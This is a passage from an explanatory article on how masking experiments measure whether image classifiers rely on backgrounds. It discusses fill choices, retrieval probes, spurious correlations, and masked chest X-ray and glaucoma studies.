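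| Training and test pictures | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| no masking | 76.2% | 68.4% |
| late masking | 78.4% | 74.8% |
| early masking | 87.0% | 88.8% |

Late masking recovers only a small part of the accuracy that early masking recovers. For a smaller ConvNeXt, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.2% when the researchers masked one stage earlier, and to 88.0% when they masked the pixels. For the largest ConvNeXt, masking one stage earlier made almost no difference. Aniraj and colleagues attribute the pattern to spatial mixing, which is weaker in the early layers of a convolutional network. A small change after late masking is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores the background.

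The same study also shows how much of a drop can be due to unfamiliar pictures. In another experiment, Aniraj and colleagues kept the body of each network fixed and trained only the final classifier. ConvNeXt-B scored 88.0% on ordinary CUB photographs and 77.5% when they masked the background at test time. A classifier trained on masked pictures scored 85.7% on masked ones, recovering about 8 of the 10.5 lost points without any background. ViT-B lost only 1.5 points, and its classifier trained on masked pictures (90.1%) did slightly better than the original (89.2%). As with Jain and colleagues' retrained ResNet, a new classifier recovers the points, and it may weigh the bird's features differently.

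On Waterbirds, masking the background at test time raised accuracy even for classifiers trained on complete photographs, by 2.6 points for ConvNeXt-B and 6.4 for ViT-B. The unfamiliar fill presumably still hurt accuracy, but removing a misleading background helped more.

### Seven kinds of fish

*ICHTHYONOMA* (Nazim-E-Alam, Rahman and Morol, 2026) tests a series of fills on the same 7,665 photographs of seven kinds of freshwater fish from Bangladesh, each with a mask. The model, BioCLIP2, is a CLIP-type model trained on pictures of living things. It chose among the seven scientific names without any training on these photographs. The fish's own pixels are unchanged in every row of the table.

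| Background | Accuracy | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| original | 68.91% | |
| weak blur | 68.44% | −0.47 (−1.34 to 0.46) |
| medium blur | 66.73% | −2.18 (−3.11 to −1.23) |
| strong blur | 66.04% | −2.87 (−3.81 to −1.94) |
| grey | 65.11% | −3.80 (−4.79 to −2.83) |
| mean colour | 65.10% | −3.81 (−4.76 to −2.81) |
| white | 60.52% | −8.39 (−9.56 to −7.25) |

White, grey and mean colour hide the same pixels, so the loss of information $I$ is essentially the same for all three. White lowers accuracy by 4.6 points more than grey, and that difference must come from the fill. Testing only white would have made the model appear more than twice as dependent on the background as testing only grey. The 3.8-point drop with grey also includes an effect of the fill, so it doesn't measure $I$ cleanly either.

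Blur is harder to interpret because it removes only part of the information. The smaller drop could mean that the blurred surroundings still help the model, or that the model handles them better because they are more natural than flat grey. The weak blur has a radius of only 1% of the picture's shorter side, so its null result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the background.

Masking also had opposite effects on different species, which the averages don't show. Strong blur raised accuracy by 8.91 points for katla and 8.66 for mrigal, lowered it by 18.38 for rui, and barely changed it for ilish. This amounts to about 307 fewer correct answers for rui and about 213 more for katla and mrigal combined. The net loss over all seven species was about 220. Grey fill also helped katla and mrigal and hurt rui.

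One possible reason is that the original backgrounds misled the model about katla and mrigal. Another is that any altered background shifts its answers among the three carps (rui, katla and mrigal), much as black squares shift a ResNet's answers towards mazes. Counting how often the model gives each name before and after the blur would help to decide between these explanations.

Other tests suggest that the fish matters far more than its surroundings. When the researchers removed the fish and filled the gap from the surrounding pixels, accuracy fell to 17.90%, where guessing among seven names would give 14.29%. Two further results are odder:

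- Cropping tightly around the fish uses no fill at all, but accuracy fell to 55.15%, lower than with any fill. Perhaps the crop changes the apparent size or proportions of the fish.
- Putting the fish on a background from another species' picture lowered accuracy by 12.15 points. But the model gave the name of that other species only 8.88% of the time, against about 15% expected by chance, so the new backgrounds were not pulling answers towards their own species.

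Nazim-E-Alam and colleagues treat all of these as stress tests rather than clean measurements of cause, and rely on agreement between the tests.

### What each fill leaves in and adds

A precise mask leaves the object's outline behind whatever the fill, so the table leaves that out.

| Fill | What else it leaves in | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | nothing | a flat, extreme colour with a hard edge; may resemble some classes |
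| Grey, or the training set's mean colour | nothing | a flat area with a hard edge, usually milder than black or white |
| The picture's own mean colour | the overall tint, such as blue for a sea | the same flat area and edge |
| Blur | colour, lighting and rough layout | softness next to a sharp object, and often a halo of the object's own colours |
| Noise | at most the picture's average and spread of colour, if the noise matches them | texture that may compete with the object |
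| Another scene | sometimes a rim of the old background | new context and traces of pasting |
| Generated content | whatever the generator infers from the visible part | invented detail, which may restore what the mask hid |
| Deleted tokens | the positions of the remaining patches, so a coarse outline | no pixels, but some object is lost if patches straddle its edge |

Filling a masked region with generated content can restore the feature that was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a generator used to fill in a dog's missing snout may well paint another snout.

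It also matters whether the mask is applied before or after normalisation, which subtracts a mean colour and divides by the standard deviation. Writing zeros before this step gives black, while writing them afterwards gives the mean colour. *Mask What Matters* (2026) gives the value for true black after normalisation as minus the mean divided by the standard deviation. Two studies that both describe their fill as "zero" may therefore have used different colours.

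*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a test in which the fill used for the hidden pixels had a large effect. With the same pixels visible in a picture of a spaniel, the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.34 when the rest was grey and 0.93 when it was blurred. For a picture of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probabilities were 0.26 and 1.00. The paper attributes the difference to the rough layout that survives blurring. However, the choice of visible pixels had been optimised with blur as the fill, which would favour blur in any case.

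A more natural-looking fill can disrupt a model more than a plain one. *ContextShift* (2026) tested object detectors and found that plain colours did the least harm, smooth gradients did slightly more, and noise with broad, cloudy patterns did the most. It suggests that such patterns compete with what the detectors learned about real scenes.

### Controls that separate the two effects

The easiest control is to repeat the test with several fills. If two flat colours hide the same pixels, the difference in accuracy between them comes from the choice of colour, which in the fish series can account for more than half of the drop. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the size of any one drop. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues ranked 102 models almost identically with the jaguar-shaped hole and with the painted-over one (a rank correlation of 0.964), although the scores differed a lot.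 Meivar and Avidan's ranking of models was also largely stable across fills.

Comparing a mask with randomly placed masks of the same area tests whether the location of the hidden region matters. To find out whether a model uses the water behind the gull, a researcher can hide the water in one test and an equal area of sky in another. If accuracy drops equally in both, the result isn't evidence that the model relies on water in particular. The control mask should match the original in shape as well as area, since scattered squares harmed performance more than one solid patch in Balasubramanian and Feizi's test. This control doesn't work for the whole background, because a randomly placed mask of that size would usually cover much of the gull.

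Box-shaped masks and dilated masks, which extend some distance beyond the object's edge, avoid tracing the object's outline. If a network still answers "sunglasses" when a plain rectangle hides them, the outline cannot be the reason. Both kinds of mask hide more than the object, which is a problem when something important lies next to it, such as the nose under the sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a rectangle may itself suggest a class such as "crate". When researchers hide the background instead, they can leave a margin of it visible around the gull. This moves the artificial edge away from the feathers but leaves some of the sea visible.

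The fish study swapped backgrounds only between species, so we can't tell how much of its 12-point accuracy drop came from the cutting and pasting. Same-class background swaps, the control used to measure the background gap, would have helped show this.

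## How much background does a model need, and when is using it a fault?

Removing the whole background can show that a model depends on it, but not how much of it the model needs. A model might need only the strip of water around a gull, or the whole harbour. Graded tests change the background in small steps, either by revealing more of it or by making it fit the object less well. A large effect in such a test doesn't necessarily mean the model is at fault, because surroundings are often good evidence about what an object is.

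### Opening the view around an object

Meivar and Avidan built the Keyhole Aperture Probe to test backbones, which are pretrained networks that turn a picture into numerical features for other programs to use. The task is retrieval: given one object in a photograph, find another object of the same category in a large collection. The probe has four steps:

1. Widen the object's mask $M_O$ by $d$ pixels in every direction. The result, $M_d$, is the part of the photograph that stays visible.
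2. Fill everything outside $M_d$ with grey.
3. Run the backbone on the altered picture and average its features over the original mask $M_O$, whatever the value of $d$. This average is the object's descriptor.
4. Compare the descriptor with those of about 845,000 objects in COCO, computed from unaltered photographs, and check whether the closest match has the right category. Matches from the same photograph don't count.

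Meivar and Avidan ran this on about 3,200 objects, with $d$ at 0, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 50 pixels and then with the full picture. Step 3 keeps the averaging region fixed because, if it grew with the visible region, the descriptor would include background features directly. With the region fixed, the surroundings can affect the descriptor only by changing the features at the object's own position.

The two ends of the scale give the object-only retention:

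$$\text{object-only retention} = \frac{\text{R@1 at } d = 0}{\text{R@1 on the full picture}},$$

where R@1 is the share of objects whose closest match is right. Six of the ten backbones appear below. The last column comes from a second test on ILIAS, a collection in which the right match is the same individual object and not just one of the same category.

| Backbone | R@1, object only | R@1, full picture | Retention | Retention on ILIAS |
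|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G/14 | 59.3% | 88.2% | 67% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 45.0% | 68.2% | 66% | 85% |
| ViT-L | 44.2% | 75.1% | 59% | 86% |
| MAE ViT-L | 13.7% | 24.1% | 57% | 79% |
| SigLIP2-L | 40.7% | 81.2% | 50% | 79% |
| EVA-02-MIM | 18.5% | 66.3% | 28% | 36% |

Across all ten, retention on COCO ranged from 28% to 67%. ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network, so the dependence doesn't require the attention mechanism that transformers use to relate distant patches.

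Object size mattered more than the choice of backbone. Average retention was 20% for the smallest third of objects, 42% for the middle third and 80% for the largest. With the sea removed, a model would usually still recognise a gull that fills the frame, but not a distant one. Removing everything outside the object spoiled 987 matches that had been right, and leaving a five-pixel ring of background only reduced that to 984.

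The wrong matches follow a pattern. Without its background, a bench matched an airplane and a frisbee matched a cake. Meivar and Avidan compared the DINOv2-G/14 descriptors of the mismatched objects with the average descriptor for their own category and the average for objects of any kind on plain backgrounds. Removing the background lowered similarity to their own category from 0.65 to 0.29 but similarity to plain-background objects only from 0.40 to 0.31, which left the descriptors slightly closer to the plain-background average. A third of the wrong matches were kites, which usually appear against an empty sky.

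The averaging excluded the grey area, so the grey must have changed the features at the object's position, which is a form of missingness bias.

### Does the probe measure the model or the grey?

Meivar and Avidan repeated the probe with other fills and compared how the ten backbones ranked. The rank correlation with the grey fill was 0.97 for black and 0.94 for blur, where 1 means an identical order. Softening the object's outline did not change the order. Replacing retrieval with a trained classifier gave a correlation of 0.87.

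Retention values can be wrong even when the ranking is stable. Compared with grey, blur raised retention by 9 to 12 points for the two strongest self-supervised backbones, DINOv2-G/14 and DINOv3-L, either because it is a more natural fill or because it leaves useful scenery visible. The researchers tested this by shuffling the background pixels, which keeps every colour but destroys the layout. Retention fell from 76.2% with blur to 62.8% for DINOv2-G/14 and from 72.2% to 55.2% for DINOv3-L, at or below the values with grey. This suggests that, for at least these two models, blur left the scene's layout visible.

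They also pasted objects into random real scenes instead of using fills. Accuracy fell for all ten backbones, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as with grey, so the drop is not specific to flat colours. But they had no same-class control like the one in the background gap, so pasting itself may have caused part of the drop.

Retention also makes weak models look better than they are. MAE ViT-L finds the right category only 24.1% of the time with the full picture, so it has little accuracy to lose. Its retention is 57%, compared with 50% for SigLIP2-L, even though SigLIP2-L is right three times as often on the object alone. When a trained classifier replaced retrieval, MAE's accuracy on full pictures rose to 58.3% and its retention fell to 41%, well below SigLIP2-L's 56%. Retention is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracies on the full picture and on the object alone.

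### Backgrounds that fit less and less well

Bersch and colleagues varied how closely the background was related in meaning to the object, rather than how much background there was. They painted the objects out of 1,137 ImageNet pictures and pasted other objects into the empty scenes. Each scene kept the class of its original object, so a scene that once held a television counted as a television background.

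To measure distance, they used the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, which holds one list of weights for each class. Two classes are close if their lists point in similar directions:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(u_i, u_j),$$

where $u_i$ is the list for class $i$. They put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. On this measure hens are close to other birds, and holsters are close to weapons. For each background they could then rank all the other classes from nearest to farthest.

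Across 35 models tested on 953,862 pasted pictures, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. It was 9 to 19 points lower (mean 14.5) for the 25 farthest classes than for the 25 nearest. Every picture in this comparison is pasted, with size and position chosen at random, so damage from pasting should largely cancel out.

Objects that are hard to recognise on any background could have turned up more often at long distances. When the researchers adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out, the mean decline shrank to 9.9 points, but all 35 models still showed a decline.

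Accuracy declines with distance on average, but not for every background. In an analysis of 260 backgrounds, it tended to rise with distance for 76, more often in human-made surroundings than in nature. This may be because a table, for example, can plausibly hold many things, but Bersch and colleagues leave the reason open.

Accuracy declines steadily with distance only when distance reflects how classifiers tell classes apart. When distance was measured by the number of steps between two words in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy, accuracy first fell and then rose. Eight of the 35 tested models helped to define the classifier-based scale, which could have made the result circular. But accuracy also fell for 21 models from unrelated families, by 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for those eight.

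As a control, the researchers also tested the objects alone. The 12-to-16-point loss of accuracy varied little between black, white and noise fills, whereas in the fish photographs white did much more harm than grey.

On pasted pictures, ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, sometimes gave a wrong answer even though many patches of the picture still pointed to the right class, so these errors did not come from failing to detect the object. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the model's top five. A rule that sometimes switched to the runner-up, based on where in the picture its support lay, raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but the researchers measured this on the same pictures they had used to choose the rule.

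### People use the background too

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) ran similar graded tests on people. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw a box marking a location, then a COCO photograph for a fifth of a second, and typed one word to name the object in the box. Each of the ten experiments had 80 participants.

When participants saw only the rectangle around the object, they named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Seeing the full photograph multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest and by 1.1 for the largest. By the probe's ratio, they retained about 21% and 91% of their full-photograph accuracy when they saw only the rectangle, while the ten backbones averaged 20% and 80%. The tasks and size groups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the backbones' heavy reliance on context for small objects looks quite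 similar to people's.

Other experiments showed what kind of background helps:

- Slight blur made no measurable difference, but heavy blur removed the benefit.
- Cutting the picture into 16 or 64 pieces and shuffling them reduced the benefit, while shuffling four large pieces did not.
- Replacing the scene with a texture that had similar low-level statistics didn't help, and slightly lowered accuracy compared with no background.
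- A scene from a picture of a different class made people less accurate than no scene at all.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network, CATNet, on ordinary photographs and ran the same tests on it, without using any human answers. The full photograph multiplied its accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and by 1.05 for the largest, and mismatched scenes lowered its accuracy too.

If people also do worse when an object is in the wrong scene, a drop in a model's accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is not enough to show a defect. But a model's reliance on background isn't acceptable just because people rely on it too. Someone who glances at a gull for a fifth of a second has to use the sea to guess what it is, while a program that counts birds for a survey can examine every pixel.

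### Dependence and spurious dependence

Meivar and Avidan acknowledge that their probe measures how much a descriptor depends on context, not whether that context is spurious. When the task is to find the right category, some of the background that masking removes is useful evidence. The background should help less in finding the same individual object, which may be why retention on ILIAS was higher for nine of the ten backbones. The ILIAS test also used a much smaller collection and different objects, so this explanation is uncertain.

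Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and counted the reasons they gave. Many papers gave more than one:

| A correlation is spurious if it | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| fails to hold on new data | 44% |
| is irrelevant to the task | 36% |
| causes social or ethical harm | 28% |
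| is one that a person would not use | 18% |
| is not causal | 4% |

Bell and Wang object that papers on image recognition often assume every background is irrelevant. One ImageNet picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, shows a person holding the catch, and the person counts as background only because the label is "tench".

The lack of a causal link between background and label is too strict a test by itself for calling a model's use of the background a fault. In Bell and Wang's example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but one can still predict the other reliably. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) combines two conditions. The background correlates with the label without being causally related to it, and errors often follow when the correlation fails at test time.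 The second condition is the one that matters to the model's users.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, base their definition on it. For them a correlation is spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They propose looking for features whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment $e$, such as a place or a time:

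$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h],$$

where $\Phi(X)$ is the feature, $h$ is one of its values and $Y$ is the label. With invented numbers, suppose half the birds at each of two sites are waterbirds. On a wild coast, 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds have water behind them, so a bird in front of water is a waterbird with probability 0.95. In a harbour town the figures are 60% and 40%, and the probability is only 0.6. If webbed feet imply a waterbird equally often at both sites, then feet pass the test and water fails.

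This comparison requires keeping the two sites' pictures apart. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the usual practice of mixing all the pictures before splitting them into training and test sets destroys the information about which links vary.

### Where the background helps and where it hurts

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, compared accuracy on full pictures with accuracy on crops around the object, using many datasets. Some of their results:

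| Pictures | Model | Full picture | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SigLIP2, a CLIP-type model | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| Fungi photographed in the wild | BioCLIP, a CLIP-type model for living things | 18.6% | 13.6% |
| CounterAnimals, common backgrounds | ConvNeXt | 87.3% | 89.2% |
| CounterAnimals, rare backgrounds | ConvNeXt | 71.6% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet-A, pictures chosen because classifiers fail on them | ConvNeXt | 10.4% | 30.0% |
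| Dogs whose backgrounds change between training and test | ConvNeXt, trained on each type of picture | 37.9% | 94.3% |

For the fungi, the researchers suggest that species grow in particular conditions, such as a type of ground, that are visible in the background. A mushroom expert would use the same sort of evidence. They add that their program for finding the object was less precise on fungi, which could also explain the loss. For the dogs, the training set paired each of four breeds with one kind of scenery, and the test set changed the pairing, so a classifier that had learned the scenery did badly.

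Cropping changes the size of the object as well as the amount of background. On ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions and places, cropping to the object raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.3%, but cropping to the centre of the picture raised it to 37.5%. So part of the gain from cropping to the object may come from enlarging it.

On CounterAnimals, cropping narrowed the difference between common and rare backgrounds only from 15.6 to 11.5 points. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, notes that animals in the rare group are often camouflaged and hard even for people to find, while those in the common group appear on white backgrounds. The camouflaged animals would be difficult even for a model that ignored the background completely.

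Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, so each one photographs the same background repeatedly. Comparing locations therefore provides a natural shift in background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on images from ten camera locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other days at those locations and at nine new ones. Both test sets contained the same kinds of animals. The error rate was 19.1% at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones. With images cropped to the animals, the error rates were 8.1% and 19.6%.

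These figures show that the model makes more errors at new locations, but not that the background causes the whole increase. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, though the error rate on cropped images still more than doubled at new locations. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and a rectangular crop still contains some background. The network is old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

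Examining a model's features can give early warning of such failures. *How many labels do you need?* (2026) compared two networks on 250 underwater pictures from five habitats. ResNet-50's features grouped the pictures mainly by habitat, while those of an adapted DINOv2 grouped them by whether a fish was present. The paper predicts that a model whose features group pictures by habitat will fail at new sites, but it may not, because the final classifier may not use the habitat information.

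A more direct test is to reduce the dependence on background and check whether ordinary accuracy improves. Meivar and Avidan trained small add-ons for three backbones so that an object's descriptor changed less when less of its surroundings was visible. On INSTRE, where the task is to find the same object in other cluttered scenes, this raised mean average precision on unaltered pictures by 3.6 to 11.9 points. The same training with ordinary crops and colour changes did not reproduce the gains. So part of the original dependence had been lowering accuracy on this task.

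### How often the link has to break

Whether a dependence is a fault also depends on how often the model will meet backgrounds that don't fit. Two of the ImageNet-9 networks, one trained on original pictures and the other on random backgrounds, allow a rough calculation. If a share $m$ of the pictures in use have random backgrounds, the two are equally accurate when

$$86.0(1-m) + 53.6m = 73.2(1-m) + 71.5m,$$

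where the left side is the accuracy of the first network. This gives $m \approx 0.42$. Below that share, the network that relies more on the background makes fewer errors overall. The break-even point for natural photographs is probably higher, because the first network had never trained on pasted pictures and some of its errors on them come from the pasting.

An average like this can hide which images the model gets wrong. A classifier that relies on the sea might be more accurate over a whole coastline than one that relies on it less, and still miss most of the gulls in car parks. If the survey is meant to find out whether gulls are moving into towns, that reliance is a fault however rare car parks are in the data.

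## What does it show if a model still answers when the object is hidden?

The reverse masking test hides the gull and leaves the sea, as in the ImageNet-9 pictures without an object. If the model still answers "waterbird", it is relying on something other than the visible bird. Medical images suit this test because doctors know which part of the body, called the region of interest, should show a disease. For pneumonia on a chest X-ray, it is the lungs. A high score with the lungs hidden may come from a spurious correlation, but it can also have harmless causes.

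Medical studies usually report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen picture without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran the test on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. They made five versions of each set:

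1. the full picture
2. the picture without the region of interest, cut along its exact outline
3. the picture without a box around the region
4. only the region, cut along its exact outline
5. only the box

They trained a separate DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on each version, then tested every network on all five versions. The chest networks were trained to detect five findings: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (pleural effusion).

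Networks trained and tested on pictures with the same masking scored an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 for effusion, including those whose pictures had no lungs. The lowest AUC for networks trained with the lungs boxed out was 0.74, for pneumonia.

Chance is too low a baseline for these scores. Sourget and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to the patient's birth year, the patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front. Without the image, this model reached an AUC of 0.72 for effusion, 0.77 for an enlarged heart and 0.60 for pneumonia. The direction of the beam matters partly because technicians often take front-to-back X-rays of patients who are too ill to stand. A network can probably infer all three facts, at least roughly, from an X-ray with the lungs removed. The networks given these X-rays beat the baseline, so they must have used other information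 too, but that could include facts the baseline leaves out, such as the choice of scanner, which could also be linked to how ill a patient is.

For effusion, Sourget and colleagues report that networks trained on full pictures had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were removed and 0.47 when only the lungs were shown. The lungs do contain usable evidence, because networks trained on lungs-only pictures did well on the same kind of picture. The 0.47 doesn't establish that the networks trained on full pictures ignored the lungs, since it may partly reflect how unfamiliar cut-out lungs look to a network trained only on whole chests. When the pictures showed a box around the lungs instead of an exact outline, the score rose to 0.91, which suggests that the networks also relied on something close to the lungs.

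### When the size of the mask gives away the label

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. Doctors check for it by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre. A cup that is wide relative to its disc suggests glaucoma, but the size of the disc alone does not.

| Version of the eye photographs | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| full picture | 0.68 |
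| without the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| without the disc, box | 0.44 |
| only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| only the disc, box | 0.64 |

The networks did little better than chance without the disc and best with the disc alone, which is roughly the pattern one would hope for. However, an exact outline also shows the disc's size, which may partly explain why it beat the box by 0.14.

Sourget and colleagues tested whether mask size could reveal the diagnosis by enlarging the masks for only one group of patients at a time, healthy or glaucoma. When they widened the cut-outs in the glaucoma photographs, the network trained on discs alone had an AUC of 1.0 at every enlargement. A wider cut-out also reveals a rim of retina around the disc, so size may not have been the only cue. The network trained with the disc hidden gives a clearer test, because widening the hidden area only removes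 content. Widening it in the glaucoma photographs still raised the AUC until the enlargement became very large, so the gain must have come from the mask.

Typical disc size differs between populations, so a network that treats a large disc as a sign of glaucoma could do worse for some groups of patients. None of this was visible in the table, which on its own would have made the networks look fairly reliable. One way to avoid the problem is to use a mask of the same size for every picture. Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, covering the disc with a circle whose width was a fixed percentage of the picture's.

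### Masking at test time and retraining on masked pictures

When researchers hide the lungs, the score means something different depending on whether they test the existing network on the masked images or train a new one on them.

The case for retraining comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to check methods that claim to identify the pixels a network relies on. Their procedure, remove and retrain, has four steps:

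1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture by their supposed importance.
2. Replace the top share of them with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A good ranking should lower accuracy a lot.

In a control experiment, a ResNet-50 trained on complete ImageNet pictures fell from 76.7% accuracy to 0.5% when a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in each picture were replaced. Another ResNet-50, trained on pictures altered in this way, scored 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the label was therefore still there, and the first network failed because the altered pictures were so unlike those it was trained on.

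Retraining therefore removes most of the missingness bias but, as with Jain and colleagues' ResNet, produces a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters more when the hidden part is the object. Suppose a network diagnoses effusion entirely from the fluid, and patients with effusion also tend to have a certain kind of tube outside the lungs. If a researcher hides the lungs and retrains, the new network will learn to use the tube. Its high score shows that the tube predicts effusion in this dataset, but the original network may never have used the tube.

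Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, put the point in terms of information. Accuracy after retraining roughly tracks

$$I(\tilde{X}; Y),$$

the mutual information between the masked picture $\tilde{X}$ and the label $Y$, meaning how much the one reveals about the other. The original network enters this quantity only if it helped to choose the mask. With a mask drawn from anatomy it doesn't enter at all.

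Their experiments on CUB also show how much the shape of the hidden region matters. After retraining, a ResNet-50 scored 71.0% when half of the pixels were hidden at random, but 28.2% when a single random rectangle of the same area was hidden. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests without retraining, scattered squares did more harm than one solid patch. Both results could be explained if the mask's appearance matters most to a network that hasn't been trained on masked images, while the lost information matters most to one that has.

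Hemelings and colleagues ran both kinds of test, hiding the same circles in each. One of their networks estimated the cup-to-disc ratio, which is the cup's width divided by the disc's. On complete pictures, it explained 77% of the variation in this ratio between photographs. When a circle 60% as wide as the picture was hidden, a retrained network explained 37% and the original explained 17%. When the circle was 20% as wide, just enough to hide the disc, the original network explained none of the variation. Lost information can't explain why the original network did worse with the smaller circle, which hid less of the picture.

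For glaucoma, the AUCs of the retrained and original networks never differed by more than 0.03. This may be because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a mask that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change it.

The two procedures support different conclusions:

| | High score with the region hidden | Low score with the region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, masked at test time | it can get the label from what is left, or from the mask | it needed the region, or the mask disrupted it |
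| New network, trained on masked pictures | what is left, or the mask, carries a signal | little usable signal is left |

On this reading, the more informative effusion result is the 0.86 from networks trained on full pictures. Those networks could already predict the label from what surrounds the lungs, but the result doesn't show how much they rely on the surroundings when the lungs are visible.

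### Harmless explanations

The hidden region may not contain all the signs of the disease. Fluid around a lung collects outside the lung tissue, often in the recesses at the bottom of the chest. The heart lies between the lungs, so removing the lungs along their outline leaves an enlarged heart visible. Removing a box around both lungs hides the heart too, which is a good reason to run both versions.

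Lung masks also miss lung tissue. An X-ray flattens the chest, so parts of the lungs lie behind the heart or below the top of the diaphragm, and annotators usually trace the visible edges of those organs. In *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*, Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured how much is lost by computing artificial X-rays from three-dimensional CT scans of 55 healthy adults and having two radiologists draw lung masks on them in the usual way. The masks left out 27.3% of the lung volume on average, 32.9% for the left lung and about 23% for the right. The two radiologists' masks were nearly identical, so agreement between annotators doesn't show that a mask is complete.

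An X-ray "without lungs" may thus still show more than a quarter of the lung volume, overlaid by other organs. The share could differ in patients, since the study scanned only healthy people lying down. The remaining lung weakens the results for exact outlines more than those for boxes, because a box covers most of the area behind the heart.

Researchers can check whether a mask covers the diseased area by comparing it with what radiologists mark. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, combined lung and heart masks from HybridGNet, which also produced the masks for *Mask of Truth*. They then extended the combined region downwards to include the recesses where fluid collects. On X-rays from Stanford, this region contained on average 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal. Hiding such a region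 would be a fairer test of whether a network needs the diseased area.

A similar explanation has been proposed for images of the eye. The glaucoma network of Hemelings and colleagues had an AUC of 0.94 on complete images and still reached 0.87 when the optic disc and a wide area around it were hidden. They attribute this to the layer of nerve fibres that spreads out from the disc and thins as glaucoma progresses. The pixels that most affected the network's output lay above and below the disc, where this layer is thickest, which supports their explanation.

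Age is a competing explanation. In the study's data, no one under 20 had glaucoma, while 82% of people aged 80 or over did. Ranking people by the five reported age bands alone would give an AUC of about 0.78. If the retina reveals a person's age, the AUC of 0.87 is much less impressive than it looks beside a chance level of 0.5. It is still higher than age alone would give, so the nerve fibres may well account for the rest.

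In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto and colleagues took skin photographs and removed the colours inside each mole or tumour, then its border, then any sign of its size. Networks trained on what remained still recognised melanoma much better than chance. The surrounding skin may hold some real evidence, such as blood vessels, but the researchers think the networks were probably using traces of how the pictures were taken.

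### Another hospital and a human reader

Real signs of disease should still help with diagnosis at another hospital, but quirks of one hospital's images probably won't. Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on 22,004 complete images from ChestX-ray14, an American collection.

| Training pictures | Effusion | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia | Collapsed tissue | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
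| full | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| no lungs, outline | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| no lungs, box | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| only lungs, outline | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| only lungs, box | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The networks trained without lungs are mostly close to chance, as expected if they had learned quirks of PadChest. But those trained on exact lung cut-outs did hardly better. All the networks were tested here on complete X-rays, which only the first row's training had included, so the unfamiliar kind of picture may have caused much of the drop. Masking the American X-rays in the same way as the training pictures would have avoided this. Hemelings and colleagues masked 1,200 photographs from another source in the same way as their training pictures. Hiding the disc and its surroundings lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.80, the same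 drop of 0.07 as on their own data. Whatever the network used outside the disc was therefore not peculiar to one clinic, but it could have been either a link with age or a sign in the nerve fibres, since both could carry over.

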